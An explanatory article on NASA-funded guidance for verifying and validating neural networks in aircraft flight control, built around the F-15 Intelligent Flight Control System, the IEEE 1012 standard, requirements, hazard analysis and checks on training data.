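# NASA-Funded Guidance for Verifying and Validating Neural Networks

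## Why NASA commissioned guidance on neural networks

In the early 2000s NASA paid researchers in West Virginia to work out how engineers should check neural networks before trusting them with an aircraft or a spacecraft. A neural network is a program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from instructions that somebody wrote. The work led to a 134-page guidebook, *Guidance for the Verification and Validation of Neural Networks* (Pullum, Taylor and Darrah, 2007), which supplemented IEEE Std 1012-1998, a standard list of software checks, with advice for programs that learn. The case study was an experimental F-15 whose flight control software contained two kinds of neural network, one of which kept learning during flight.

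### Verification, validation and the Fairmont facility

Engineers check software through verification and validation (V&V). Verification checks that a product meets its specification, and validation checks that it serves its intended use. An autopilot that holds altitude as tightly as its specification demands passes verification, but it fails validation if the pilots needed it to hold a rate of climb instead. NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) formally defines verification as checking that the products of each development phase satisfy the conditions set at the start of that phase. Its definition of validation includes checking that the software solves the right problem, for instance by modelling physical laws correctly.

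Independent V&V (IV&V) is V&V done by an organisation separate from the developer. *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002) adds that this organisation should not be the buyer or have any stake in whether the software succeeds. The organisation goes through the developer's V&V again step by step, which costs money. The draft NASA rules cited in the paper required crewed missions and any programme above $100 million to pay for IV&V.

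NASA runs its IV&V programme from Fairmont, West Virginia, at a facility now named after the mathematician Katherine Johnson. The programme began in 1993, according to WVU Today's *The sky is not the limit* (2019), and has a long partnership with West Virginia University. Its staff examine mission software that others develop. NASA lists the International Space Station, the Space Launch System rocket and the Artemis Moon programme among the projects they support.

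### Networks with fixed weights and networks that keep learning

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a number attached to it, its weight. A unit multiplies every input by the matching weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and f is the curve. The F-15's pre-trained network used the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. The curve has to bend because, if f were a straight line, any stack of units would reduce to one weighted sum, and the network could not reproduce a complicated relationship.

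Training is the search for good weights, a table of numbers set by a learning algorithm rather than by an engineer. Engineers assemble a training set of inputs paired with desired outputs. One entry in the F-15's training data, given by Mackall and colleagues, pairs a speed of Mach 0.2, an angle of attack of −2 degrees and a sideslip angle of 2 degrees with an aerodynamic coefficient of 0.000782. The algorithm compares the network's output with the desired output, adjusts the weights to reduce the error (usually the mean squared difference) and repeats this until it meets a stopping rule.

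A pre-trained network finishes learning before it goes into service. Its weights then stay fixed, so the same input always produces the same output. An online-learning network keeps adjusting while it operates. Mackall and colleagues also describe online learners as working without a teacher, meaning without correct answers to copy, but the timing of the learning is what matters for V&V.

### The flight control system behind the guidance

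The F-15 project, the Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS), was a response to accidents. Mackall and colleagues count at least ten aircraft that suffered major flight control failures over thirty years, with more than 1,100 deaths. The US National Transportation Safety Board had called for research into backup systems. A conventional flight controller depends on a model of the intact aircraft, so it keeps giving commands suited to an intact aircraft even after a rudder jams or part of a wing surface breaks off.

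The model consists largely of stability and control derivatives, which are numbers that describe how the forces and turning moments on an aircraft respond to its motion and to its control surfaces. For example, one derivative gives how strongly the nose pitches as the angle of attack changes, and another gives how much roll a degree of aileron produces. Engineers can measure these numbers in a wind tunnel for an undamaged aircraft, but not for every kind of damage an aircraft might suffer.

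The first version of the IFCS dealt with this in four parts, which a fact sheet, NASA's *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002), sets out most clearly. A pre-trained network held the wind-tunnel values. It was really a family of small networks, each with three to five inputs drawn from Mach number, altitude, angle of attack, sideslip and the positions of the control surfaces, and it supplied the derivatives to expect in the current flight condition. A parameter-identification routine estimated the actual derivatives from the way the aircraft was responding. The third part, an online-learning network called Dynamic Cell Structure (DCS), learned the difference between the two. The controller then worked, in outline, with

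derivative used = wind-tunnel value + learned correction

and recalculated its feedback gains, the settings that govern how hard it reacts to a deviation, ten times a second.

Suppose the left aileron jams. The pre-trained network still supplies the roll response of a healthy aircraft because its weights cannot change. The identification routine detects that the same command now produces less roll, and the DCS network stores the shortfall for that speed and altitude. The controller then has a more accurate model of the aircraft and can command more from the surfaces that still work.

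DCS builds a map instead of sending the raw difference straight to the controller, which would have passed on sensor noise and described only the present moment. Each node in the map stands for a region of flight conditions. When a new reading arrives, the stored value of the nearest node becomes the output. Learning moves the nodes and strengthens or weakens the links between neighbours, so a correction learned in one flight condition is available when the aircraft returns to it. In *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues ran one of the system's five DCS networks in a West Virginia University simulator on twenty frames of data a second, each holding four sensor readings and three derivative errors.

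NASA was cautious about the learning software. Fifteen flights in 1999 tested only the pre-trained network and the controller, in a small part of the aircraft's range of speeds and altitudes. More flights in 2002 were to gather data for the identification routine, and the learning software was due to fly in 2003. One of the project's three stated objectives was to develop procedures for the V&V of flight-critical neural network software, so the F-15 project tested V&V methods as well as the controller. DCS belongs to this first generation. Burken (2006) explains that the second generation adapted without identifying any parameters, using networks that worked on the difference between the response the pilot should get and the aircraft's actual response. *The NASA F-15 Intelligent Flight Control Systems* describes these networks as reducing that error regardless of its cause.

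### Why ordinary checks fall short

In a conventional safety-critical program, an engineer can trace a requirement through the design to the lines of code that implement it and the test that exercises them. Requirements for a neural network can't be traced this way because its code only multiplies, adds and applies activation functions, and the same lines with different weights would compute something else. For example, a sample specification in the 2002 report requires that no derivative be wrong by more than 15 per cent and that the average error stay below 5 per cent. Whether the network meets that requirement depends on all its weights together.

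Reviewing the code is still worthwhile. Mackall and colleagues report that NASA researchers broke the network software into modules so that testers could examine its internal workings as they would with any other program. This catches programming mistakes, but they make clear that code verification checks the software and not the training, and a network without coding errors can still have learned the wrong thing.

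This leaves testing with data. In their survey *Verification and validation of neural networks*, Taylor, Darrah and Moats (2003) observe that running a network on data similar to its training set is one of the few ways to confirm that it has learned its task. They consider this adequate for most uses, but not for safety-critical or mission-critical ones. One problem is that tests only sample points, and a network can misbehave between them. Mackall and colleagues also warn that a low mean squared error, being an average, does not show that training succeeded across the whole range of flight conditions.

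How serious this is depends on the network. Ten values for each of five inputs make 100,000 combinations, all of which a computer can test, but each additional input multiplies that number by ten. Dense testing was therefore feasible for the small pre-trained networks on the F-15, although it left gaps between the tested points. Taylor and colleagues also call the outcome of training non-deterministic. Two training runs may produce different weights, but a network with fixed weights is as repeatable as any other program.

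Software approval assumes that the software tested is the same as the software flown, but online learning changes a DCS network during flight. Two aircraft with identical software would have different networks after different flights. The learning also matters most just after damage, when the data least resemble what engineers tested on the ground. Liu and colleagues add that data arriving at uneven rates or with sudden jumps can make such a network learn badly and pass poor estimates to the controller.

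Their conclusion that existing V&V techniques are "practically useless" for online learners goes too far. Testers can still check each module of the DCS code, compare one version with another and measure how long the network takes to adapt, all of which Mackall and colleagues recommend. But tests before flight cannot verify a state that the network has not yet reached.

Liu and colleagues therefore built tools to do part of the checking during flight. One monitors whether the learning remains stable. The other, a novelty detector, draws a boundary around data from normal flight and measures how far each new reading falls outside it. They drew the boundary from 800 data points, covering forty seconds of normal simulated flight, then tested two failures: a left stabilator (the movable tail surface) stuck at 3 degrees, and a right aileron with half its surface missing. Each failure began at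 the hundredth frame of a ten-second run. The novelty scores jumped after that frame in both runs and were higher for the aileron, the more serious damage.

Two simulated failures are a limited test of the detector. The detector is also inherently difficult to use in this aircraft, because the online network exists to learn from unfamiliar data. An alarm can indicate to the crew or the software that something has changed, but someone or something must still decide whether the network should learn from the change or be shielded from it. Liu and colleagues say a monitor would need extensive knowledge of the aircraft to make that decision.

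### From a student's study to a guidebook

Broderick (1997) wrote the first document in the line, *Knowledge-Based Aircraft Automation*, as a student at Loyola Marymount University, on a graduate research grant from NASA Dryden, the agency's flight research centre in California. One part is a managers' guide to the uses of artificial intelligence in aircraft. The other concerns a neural flight controller that NASA's Ames Research Center had developed for the F-15, which Dryden needed some way of evaluating before flight. Broderick extended NASA's standard approach to software verification and validation to cover neural networks. Later authors built on different standards, but they also added to existing procedures.

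A process guide from Ames followed in 2001, but little record of it remains. *Online Learning Flight Control for Intelligent Flight Control Systems (IFCS)* (Niewoehner, 2001) reports to Dryden on work done between February 2000 and March 2001, including a review of an "IFC V&V Process Guide Book". This is probably the Ames guide, though the title alone is not enough to confirm it.

The 2002 report, dated 12 June, was a joint effort by Dryden and Ames. Dale Mackall of Dryden, Stacy Nelson of a consulting company and Johann Schumann of the Research Institute for Advanced Computer Science wrote it. They organised their checks around IEEE/EIA 12207, a standard for the software life cycle, and mentioned IEEE 1012 only as further reading. They also thanked Brian Taylor, later the guidebook's second author, for answering questions. The guidebook uses a different framework and a different list of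 tasks. The report mainly covers pre-trained networks and leaves a full treatment of online learners to research then under way. Schumann wrote in an appendix that nobody had yet developed standard V&V methods even for pre-trained networks.

Taylor, Darrah and Christina Moats published their survey in August 2003, confirming that judgement from a wider reading. They found that several experimental approaches were emerging but none had become dominant. They also assessed how well each would fit with traditional V&V, a sensible question if the aim was to supplement an existing standard. Besides aircraft, they considered autonomous agents for mission control, and safety assessors and reactor controllers in the nuclear industry. Taylor and Darrah went on to write the guidebook with Laura Pullum.

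By then the Fairmont facility had become the client. It contracted a local body, the Institute for Scientific Research, to study the problem and produce a comprehensive guide for adaptive systems. The Institute produced reports in 2004 and 2005, and the first book, the methods volume, followed in November 2005 with a 2006 copyright date. In *Methods and Procedures for the Verification and Validation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Taylor (2005) presented ten chapters on the more promising techniques as the first steps of the research, and promised a guide aligned with the IEEE standard. The promised guidebook, by Pullum and colleagues, is dated December 2006, and the paperback went on sale in April 2007.

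The publisher's description of the guidebook mentions more than five years of applied research. It also quotes Martha Wetherholt, NASA's manager for software assurance and safety, who calls the book realistic and practical. Her statement in the same passage that NASA sponsored the work is good evidence of its funding, but that sponsorship makes her praise weak evidence of the book's quality.

Another reason to read the guidance with some care is that it draws its lessons from a case study that its authors' own employer helped to build. The Fairmont facility exists to keep checkers apart from developers, yet the Fairmont institute it hired had, according to Niewoehner's list, specified flight computer hardware for the F-15, analysed both networks and drafted the software's V&V plan. Taylor worked on the development and flight qualification of the IFCS. This work gave the authors practical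 knowledge that few others had.

### One institute, probably, under two names

Niewoehner's report of June 2001, the Dryden and Ames report a year later, and NASA's fact sheet of September 2002 all name an Institute for Software Research. A press release carried by SpaceNews (2003) in September 2003 instead names an Institute for Scientific Research, also headquartered in Fairmont. NASA later credited the Institute for Scientific Research with the place on the IFCS team that the earlier documents give to the Institute for Software Research. The matching initials also suggest that the two names refer to the same organization, as does the listing of Brian Taylor under the earlier name in the Dryden and Ames report and under the later one in the guidebook.

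An account of a September 2003 conference, reposted as Protein's *Space Elevator*, calls the Institute for Scientific Research "recently formed", which suggests it was a new organisation rather than a renamed one. The writer may have mistaken a new name for a new organisation, or a new organisation may have absorbed the old one's staff and contracts. A change of name between September 2002 and September 2003 is more likely, but no document states this.

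Alan Mollohan, the local congressman, promoted the Institute as a way of bringing software work to northern West Virginia. By 2007 the guidebook described Taylor's post at the Institute in the past tense and placed Darrah at the West Virginia High Technology Consortium Foundation. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) also had a co-author, Steve Yokum, at the foundation, in Fairmont. The foundation seems to have taken over at least some of the Institute's people and F-15 work, though it is unclear whether the two merged.

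## How the guidance adds neural network tasks to IEEE 1012

The guidebook supplements IEEE 1012, a list of checks that covers a software project from contracting through maintenance. IEEE 1012 specifies each check's inputs and outputs, and it requires fewer checks where a failure would do little harm.

### Processes, activities and tasks

The list has three levels: processes, activities and tasks. Wallace, Ippolito and Cuthill explain them in *Reference Information for the Software Verification and Validation Process* (1996), a guide for health-care software from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A process consists of activities, which contain tasks. For example, software V&V is a process, one of its activities deals with requirements, and one task in that activity is to evaluate the software requirements. Every software development activity has a matching V&V activity.

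According to a catalogue entry for the 1998 edition, IEEE's *Software Verification and Validation Plans* (1998), the standard's purposes include defining each task's inputs and outputs and setting minimum tasks for each of four software integrity levels. These levels, which grade how much depends on the software, were new, and IEEE (1998) listed them first among the changes in that revision.

The next edition, approved in 2004, defines the levels, and IEEE (2005) describes that edition's changes to the 1998 text as minor. Level 4 is for software whose failure would have grave consequences, such as loss of life, with no possible mitigation. At level 3, the consequences are serious, such as permanent injury, but can be at least partially mitigated. Level 2 covers minor consequences that can be completely mitigated, and level 1 covers negligible consequences. The contents list of a 1998 IEEE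 draft shows the same arrangement of tables: one for the tasks with their inputs and outputs, one for the minimum tasks at each level, and one for optional tasks.

A higher level requires more tasks, done more thoroughly. In the 2004 text, a level 4 hazard analysis might consider the failure of each module and have its own formal record, while a level 3 analysis may consider only significant failures and be recorded informally in the design review. The whole system takes the level of its most critical part, and a tool that inserts or translates code takes the level of the software it affects. IEEE gives compilers and code generators as examples. A program that trains a neural network arguably belongs with them, because it produces the weights that determine the network's output.

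Pullum and colleagues follow the standard's six processes in their main chapter, with one section for each:

- Management plans the V&V work and supervises it.
- Acquisition covers the buyer's side of the contract.
- Supply covers the supplier's side.
- Development runs from the first concept to installation.
- Operation covers the software in use.
- Maintenance covers later changes.

According to the publisher's description, Pullum and colleagues considered every process, activity and task in IEEE 1012, and readers can use the book as a cross-reference to the standard.

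Development gets most of the attention, but the Dryden and Ames report shows why a network needs checks in the other IEEE 1012 processes too. For management, Mackall and colleagues want the project team to include neural network experts and V&V engineers who have tested safety-critical networks. For acquisition and supply, they want the contract to contain acceptance criteria and the buyer to confirm that the supplier can meet the requirements. If a project reuses an older pre-trained network, someone has to check that loading it into the new system has not altered the weights. This check would fit under maintenance.

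### Finding the gaps

The guidance team decided what to add by mapping standards, process guidance, earlier research and documents from the IFCS project against each other. A gap was anything a neural network needed that was missing from the standard.

For example, IEEE 1012 divides the development process into concept, requirements, design, implementation, test, and installation and checkout. In the requirements activity, a checker evaluates whether the software requirements are correct, complete, accurate, consistent and testable. Mackall and colleagues say that a network's requirements must also describe its type, learning algorithm, inputs and outputs, acceptable errors and, for a pre-trained network, its training set. The checker can cover all of this in the existing evaluation task, so the standard needs only more detail there.

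Training is harder to place because it is partly design and partly implementation. It begins after engineers have chosen the network's structure and ends before they have anything to test. The design tasks in the 2004 edition include traceability analysis, interface analysis and the preparation of test plans, but none of them involves checking whether a network has learned what it should.

Earlier research suggested techniques for filling such gaps. In a 2003 survey, Taylor and colleagues sorted the methods into five groups, which *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019) lists as automated testing and test-data generation, run-time monitoring, formal methods, cross-validation and visualization. The guidebook has separate sections on monitoring and visualization.

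The 2019 review also disputes this way of sorting. It argues that many traditional V&V techniques no longer work on neural networks and that the old categories could hold back new ones, so it groups methods by what each is meant to achieve. The objection also applies to the gap mapping, because comparing documents reveals missing tasks but can overlook a listed task that no longer works. Traceability analysis, for instance, stays on the IEEE list although nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights. However, engineers who already had to follow IEEE 1012 could use a supplement to it immediately, whereas someone would first have had to adopt a new scheme.

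In the 2002 Dryden and Ames report, Mackall and colleagues followed a different standard, IEEE/EIA 12207. They discussed how seven kinds of verification from that standard (contract, process, requirements, design, code, integration and documentation) apply to adaptive systems, and covered validation in a separate chapter. IEEE 1012 puts verification and validation together under each development activity, lists inputs and outputs for every task and adjusts the work to the integrity level. By comparison, many checks in the 2002 report are only instructions. For example, the report says to verify the network's topology but doesn't define what counts as a pass.

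The two standards are still closely related. IEEE 1012 takes its six processes from ISO/IEC 12207, the international standard on which the IEEE/EIA version is based. IEEE (1998) also issued a supplement that correlates the terms, processes and documents of 1012 with those of IEEE/EIA 12207.1, a companion volume on life-cycle data. Moving a check from the 2002 report into the IEEE 1012 list therefore mostly means finding the right activity and adding the details the report omits, which are the inputs, the outputs and the integrity levels at which the check is compulsory.

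### A life cycle with training in it

A traditional "waterfall" project finishes its requirements before it starts the design, and its design before it starts the code. The guidebook's modified life cycle has a loop in it, and design and training repeat until the developers accept the network. Mackall and colleagues describe a typical sequence for a pre-trained network:

1. Train the network on more and more complex training sets until it reaches the smallest error with the fewest weights.
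2. Fix the weights.
3. Run the network on test data that played no part in training, and check that the error is comparable to the error in training.
4. Compare the outputs with the desired values and record the minimum, maximum and average error.

If the result is not good enough, the engineers change the structure or the data and begin again. They usually choose even the number of units this way, by watching how the error falls during training.

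Mackall and colleagues compare the procedure to building a series of prototypes, each more complete than the last. The comparison holds for the schedule but less well for the testing. A programmer who repairs one module of a prototype can often leave the tests of unrelated modules alone. But in a network of the F-15's type, as Mackall and colleagues explain when discussing slow training, changing one weight may alter the response over the entire range of inputs. Retraining to fix an error at high altitude could therefore introduce one at low altitude. Earlier test results no longer count, so the safe course is to repeat the full set of tests after every round of retraining.

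Reusing test data also makes a pass less meaningful. If engineers keep adjusting a failing network and retesting it on the same data, they eventually choose a design partly because it does well on those examples. One remedy is to keep some data back until the final decision. The 2002 report provides a basis for this by mentioning cross-validation data for choosing the structure and an independent set for testing, but it does not say how often engineers may reuse the test set.

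IEEE 1012 can accommodate repeated training. One of its management tasks is to assess each proposed change and decide which checks to repeat, and a project can treat every retraining as a change. The standard also lets a project adapt the minimum tasks when a technology merges or removes development steps. The example in the 2004 text is automatic code generation, and training is a similar case.

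For an online-learning network, acceptance cannot mean that learning is over. The developers accept the code, the starting state and the rules for learning.

### Requirements: what the network must output and may learn

Engineers need a target to know when to stop the loop. The guidebook has a section on requirements for adaptive systems, but the fullest worked example is the sample specification in the Dryden and Ames report. It was written for the F-15's pre-trained network, which flew as Class B software, NASA's class for experimental vehicles. Mackall and colleagues say the specification contains only some of what Class A software, for crewed flight vehicles, would need.

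The specification opens with the network's purpose, which is to supply derivatives accurate enough to keep the aircraft stable throughout its flight envelope (the range of speeds and altitudes in which it may fly). Engineers cannot test this goal on the network alone, because stability also depends on the controller. The rest of the specification breaks the goal down into measurable requirements. The network must produce 44 values and run about 40 times a second on the aircraft's Motorola processor, using less than 512 kilobytes of permanent memory and 256 kilobytes of working memory.

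The inputs are also limited to altitudes from 5,000 to 50,000 feet and speeds from Mach 0.2 to Mach 1.6. Any reading outside these ranges is replaced by the nearest limit, so at 3,000 feet the network receives 5,000 and returns the derivatives for 5,000 feet, which look normal. The specification states that the envelope excludes the landing configuration, but a reader who missed that line could use the network in a configuration it was not trained for.

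One of these limits is based on how the healthy aircraft operates. The canards, small control surfaces ahead of the wing, can move to 15 degrees, but the training data stop at 5 because the flight control schedule never commands more. If a failure pushed a canard to 12 degrees and the sensor reported it correctly, the network would still calculate as if the canard were at 5. Because the system is intended for damaged aircraft, reviewers ought to question that limit when they check the requirements.

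The permitted error also needs care, because the specification states it in two different ways. Near the beginning, it limits the maximum error to about 15 per cent of the variable's range and the root-mean-square error to about 5 per cent. The verification clause applies the same percentages to the maximum and average errors, without mentioning the range.

The difference matters most when a derivative is close to zero. If a derivative varies between −1 and 1, 15 per cent of its range is 0.3, so the network could return −0.2 where the true value is 0.1 and still pass. The controller would then calculate its commands as if the aircraft responded in the opposite direction. If the limit were 15 per cent of the true value, the largest error allowed at that point would be 0.015, which is twenty times stricter.

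"Average" is ambiguous as well. The root-mean-square error of n tests is

RMS error = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n]

where each e is the difference between the network's output and the correct value. Squaring stops positive and negative errors from cancelling. Errors of +10 and −10 per cent have a plain average of zero but an RMS of 10, so the same network could pass one version of the requirement and fail the other. A checker who evaluates the requirements should get one definition agreed before training starts.

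To set a figure such as 15 per cent, Mackall and colleagues suggest varying the controller's gains, finding out how much variation the aircraft tolerates, and deriving the network's maximum error from the result. The sample specification includes tests of this kind. One increases three important derivatives by 100 per cent and reduces them by 50 per cent, and the flying qualities must remain acceptable throughout. Another adds errors to the network's inputs, such as errors of up to 2 degrees in the angle of attack, in steps of a quarter of a degree.

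If the aircraft passes, a limit of 15 per cent leaves plenty of room for those three derivatives, but passing is weaker support for the others. The tests also apply the input errors in only two flight conditions, Mach 0.64 at 16,000 feet and Mach 1.35 at 34,000 feet. Both are well away from the speed of sound, around which the report warns that gains can change rapidly and must be more accurate.

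The last part of the requirement specifies what the network may learn. The pre-trained network may learn nothing once training is over, but the requirement for a DCS network needs more detail. Mackall and colleagues propose acceptance criteria such as a range of error percentages, a maximum number of learning cycles and a time limit for learning. They also propose verifying any mathematical proof that the learning is stable, a subject that belongs with convergence. A specification could usefully also state when learning must stop, for example when a sensor fails, and the largest correction that the network may pass to the controller.

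### Hazard analysis: from bad data to the aircraft

Hazard analysis is the study of what happens if the network does something other than what its requirements describe. Under IEEE 1012, the checkers do this analysis on the concept and repeat it on the requirements and the design, because each stage can introduce new ways to fail.

The 2002 report describes a related technique, failure modes and effects testing, in which engineers make a part fail and observe the consequences. Mackall and colleagues apply it to the inputs of the pre-trained network, including sensors that have failed and sensors that have drifted within their tolerance. These failures occur during flight, but a network can also have a fault from its training, so a hazard analysis has to start with training.

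In a hypothetical case, the pitching response to the stabilator at a certain speed and altitude is 0.010 per degree, ignoring the sign, but somebody has entered it in the aircraft database as 0.005. The fault then propagates as follows.

The training program treats 0.005 as the correct answer, and the network learns it accurately, so training error is low. The test data are separate from the training data, but for this network both came from a detailed simulation of the aircraft. If the simulation uses the same database, the test data contain the same mistake and the network passes. Checking the output against its valid range does not catch the mistake either, because 0.005 is a plausible value.

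In flight, the controller has to produce a pitching moment of 0.05. It divides by the derivative and commands 10 degrees of stabilator when 5 would do, so the aircraft pitches twice as hard as intended. The controller detects the excess and corrects it, again with twice the movement required. Depending on the delays in the system, the nose may settle after an overshoot or swing back and forth by growing amounts. A real controller uses many derivatives at once, so the effect wouldn't match this arithmetic exactly, but the error would be in the same direction.

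The complete IFCS had some protection, because the DCS network would learn the missing 0.005 and add it back. But the correction exists only for flight conditions in which the network has had time to learn, and it depends on the identification routine's data having the same form as the pre-trained network's. Mackall and colleagues warn that otherwise the system compares sensor data with a dissimilar aircraft model and can produce wrong coefficients. The 1999 flights had no online network, so a fault of this kind would have gone directly to the controller.

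Tracing the path gives the checkers several places to intervene. They can compare the training data with a source other than the simulation, such as the original wind-tunnel records. They can require an alarm when the DCS correction is large even though the aircraft is undamaged. The test that halves three derivatives happens to cover this case, because one of the three is the pitching response to the stabilator. It would not have covered a faulty value that was a third of the true one or had the wrong sign.

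The path also affects the integrity level. If the oscillation could destroy the aircraft and nobody could stop it, the network belongs at level 4. A conventional controller that the pilot could switch to would be a mitigation, and might justify level 3 if tests showed there was enough time to switch.

Estimating the likelihood of such a failure is much harder. The researchers conceded in the methods volume that risk guidance for the special characteristics of neural networks was needed but did not yet exist. General frameworks for calculating software risk were not specific to neural networks, and in some cases could not be applied to them. The researchers offered possible techniques and starting points.

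This is difficult partly because a network with fixed weights does not fail at random. In the invented case, it gives the wrong derivative every time the aircraft reaches that speed and altitude, so the probability of failure is the probability of flying under those conditions. Engineers could estimate that from a flight plan if they knew which conditions trigger the fault, but then they would already have corrected it. If the network learns online, those conditions can also change.

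### The tasks set out by activity

The table matches the development activities of IEEE 1012 with topics from the guidebook and checks from the 2002 report. The matching is a reconstruction, so the guidebook may word or place its tasks differently. The last column lists the record a second checker would need to confirm the result.

| IEEE 1012 activity | Topic in Pullum and colleagues | Added check, from Mackall and colleagues | Evidence |
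|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Hazard analysis; choice of network | Include the network in the system requirements and architecture | A description of the network's role and a first list of hazards |
| Requirements | Requirements for adaptive systems | Check the input ranges, permitted errors, learning algorithm and stopping rule | A specification with a measurable limit for every output |
| Design, including training | Training set analysis; modified life cycle; configuration management | Check the training data, the structure and the progress of training | The data sets, the error curve, and the minimum, maximum and average error |
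| Implementation | Testing considerations | Test each code module; confirm that loading has not altered the weights | Module test results and a comparison of the weights |
| Test | Testing considerations; simulation | Test with independent data, failed inputs and worst-case timing | Error figures, failure test results and timing measurements |
| Installation and checkout | Operational monitors | Check the network's data as transmitted from the aircraft to the ground | A comparison of transmitted and expected values |

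For the test row, Mackall and colleagues start with software models on an ordinary workstation, move on to two simulators with increasing amounts of flight hardware, and finish with the aircraft itself. They do as much as possible on the cheapest setup and test thoroughly at each step before moving to the next.

The standard does not require any of these additions. Only the minimum tasks for the chosen integrity level count towards conformance, so a developer could leave out every network check in the table and still claim to have followed IEEE 1012. A buyer who wants the checks done has to say so in the contract. This should happen during acquisition, when the buyer and the checkers decide, under the standard, how much V&V the project will get.

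## Judging whether the training data are adequate

A buyer who writes neural network checks into a contract needs to include one for the training data, because the data serve as part of the specification. The F-15's written requirements fixed the network's inputs, outputs and permitted error, but only the training set gave the correct outputs for particular flight conditions. If one of its values is wrong, a well-trained network will reproduce the mistake.

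*Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications*, by Nabney, Paven and colleagues, describes a joint project by Aston University and Lloyd's Register, which assesses the safety of commercial systems. They compare the program that trains a network to a compiler and the finished weights to machine code, so the data take the place of source code. They conclude that the data become part of the program and need the same control as other project documents.

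The training data replace only part of a specification, because they give correct outputs for specific inputs. The network's structure and training determine its outputs between those inputs. Someone still has to specify how much error is permitted and how to handle out-of-range inputs.

Pullum and colleagues gave training set analysis its own section in the guidebook. The detailed checks on the F-15's data come from the 2002 Dryden and Ames report.

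### Where the data came from and whether they are correct

Wind-tunnel measurements went into a database for the F-15, and engineers used it to generate 34 training sets for the network, each with between about 500 and 100,000 records. A reviewer has to trace records back through these stages because an error can enter at any of them.

The history of the training data should include the instruments used to record them. In one of the systems that Nabney and colleagues assessed, a neural network scored sleep from recordings of brain activity. They found that nobody had analysed how a different type of recorder would affect the results.

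Comparing values with their valid ranges catches gross errors, and checking the units catches others. Schumann's appendix to the 2002 report cites the Mars Climate Orbiter as the classic example of a failure caused by inconsistent units. A wrong but plausible value, like the halved pitching response in the hazard example, passes both checks. To find it, a reviewer needs to compare it with a second source or with neighbouring values.

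Mackall and colleagues recommend comparing neighbouring data points with a sensitivity analysis. The reviewer changes one input by a small step, then calculates how fast the output changes and how fast that rate changes. A sudden jump indicates either a faulty entry or a real feature of the aircraft, such as the change in its behaviour near the speed of sound.

They also ask reviewers to check the interpolation of the wind-tunnel data for gaps. Wind-tunnel tests give values only at the settings measured, and engineers calculate the rest. The sample training data in their report show the effect. The first two columns below pair sideslip with one aerodynamic coefficient, at Mach 0.2 and an angle of attack of −4 degrees. The third column is calculated by straight-line interpolation between the values at 0, 5, 10 and 15 degrees.

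| Sideslip (degrees) | Coefficient in the training data | Value on the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | |
| 2 | 0.000371 | 0.000372 |
| 5 | 0.000930 | |
| 7.5 | −0.001758 | −0.001758 |
| 10 | −0.004445 | |
| 12.5 | −0.005766 | −0.005766 |
| 15 | −0.007087 | |
| 20 | −0.005062 | |

The match is so close that somebody almost certainly interpolated the rows at 2, 7.5 and 12.5 degrees, probably from a database with one value every 5 degrees. These rows make the training set larger without adding any information about the aircraft.

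The gap matters because the coefficient changes sign between 5 and 10 degrees. The straight line puts the change at about 5.9 degrees, but without a measurement in between, the true change could be at 5.2 degrees or at 9. A sensitivity analysis of the finished training set would not reveal a problem between the two values, because a straight line is smooth. The reviewer therefore needs a list of the points measured in the wind tunnel.

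Nabney and colleagues found the same practice in an engine management system. Its designers divided each input into 16 bands, had measurements for relatively few combinations of bands and estimated the rest by linear interpolation, which left corners in the control surface. The project aimed to replace the interpolation with a network, but a network trained on interpolated values would learn the corners too.

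### Whether the data reach the conditions that matter

Before checking ranges, a reviewer has to check that the data contain the right inputs. Mackall and colleagues use the example of landing, where flap setting and landing gear position matter as well as speed, altitude and angle of attack. A data set without the flap setting could cover every speed and altitude and still not distinguish an aircraft with its flaps up from one with its flaps down, even though the two fly differently.

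The data should cover the entire domain that the network has to learn, including the whole boundary or a good sample of it, not just its corners and midpoints. On the F-15, the upper limit on the angle of attack was 20 degrees at speeds up to Mach 0.85 or at altitudes of 25,000 feet and above, and 14 degrees everywhere else. A reviewer who checked only the highest and lowest value of each input would miss the step in this boundary.

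The sample data also conflict with the specification on sideslip. The specification replaces any sideslip above 10 degrees with 10, but the sample rows go up to 20. Either those rows train the network on inputs it will never receive, or one of the documents is out of date.

A more serious problem is that when some of the networks had large errors or grew too big, the engineers reduced the flight envelope to avoid the regions responsible. Mackall and colleagues say no data exist on which networks this affected. Removing a region is legitimate if the system never uses the network there, but a region that is hard to learn may be one where the aircraft's behaviour changes quickly. Without a record, a later reviewer could not tell where each network's coverage stopped.

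Rare and dangerous conditions need a separate check because they often involve several inputs at once. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, cite an accident in which a camera failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. A data set could contain many white trucks and bright skies but never the two together. In another accident, rain, the angle of the car and the direction of the sun combined to make sensors miss street signs, lane markings and even pedestrians.

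Engineers cannot safely collect data for some of these cases. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) describes augmentation, which means adding samples where collection would be too costly, slow or dangerous. If the added samples come from a simulator, the reviewer must check where the simulator's own numbers came from.

### Scaling and separate test data

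Altitude on the F-15 runs to 50,000 feet, while the Mach number stops at 1.6. Engineers usually bring such inputs to a similar size before training, for example with

scaled value = (value − mean) / standard deviation

The reviewer should confirm that training, testing and flight use the same units, means and standard deviations. Poor scaling can slow learning and can make a failed training run look successful.

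Schumann gives the example of a flight control network with very small outputs. By default, the training program stopped when the sum of squared errors fell below 0.001. It stopped after only 100 iterations and reported success, because the outputs were so small that even a bad network had an error below the limit. The F-15 sample data would have caused the same problem. A network that returned zero for all 15 sample training rows would have a sum of squared errors of about 0.00022, and would pass without having learned anything.

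The F-15 specification required the separate test data to cover the full range of every input. Most of the sample test rows use sideslip angles halfway between those in the training set, and their values are also halfway between the neighboring training values. At 8.75 degrees, for instance, the test value is −0.003103, and the average of the training values on either side is −0.003102. One test row, at 20 degrees, repeats a training input.

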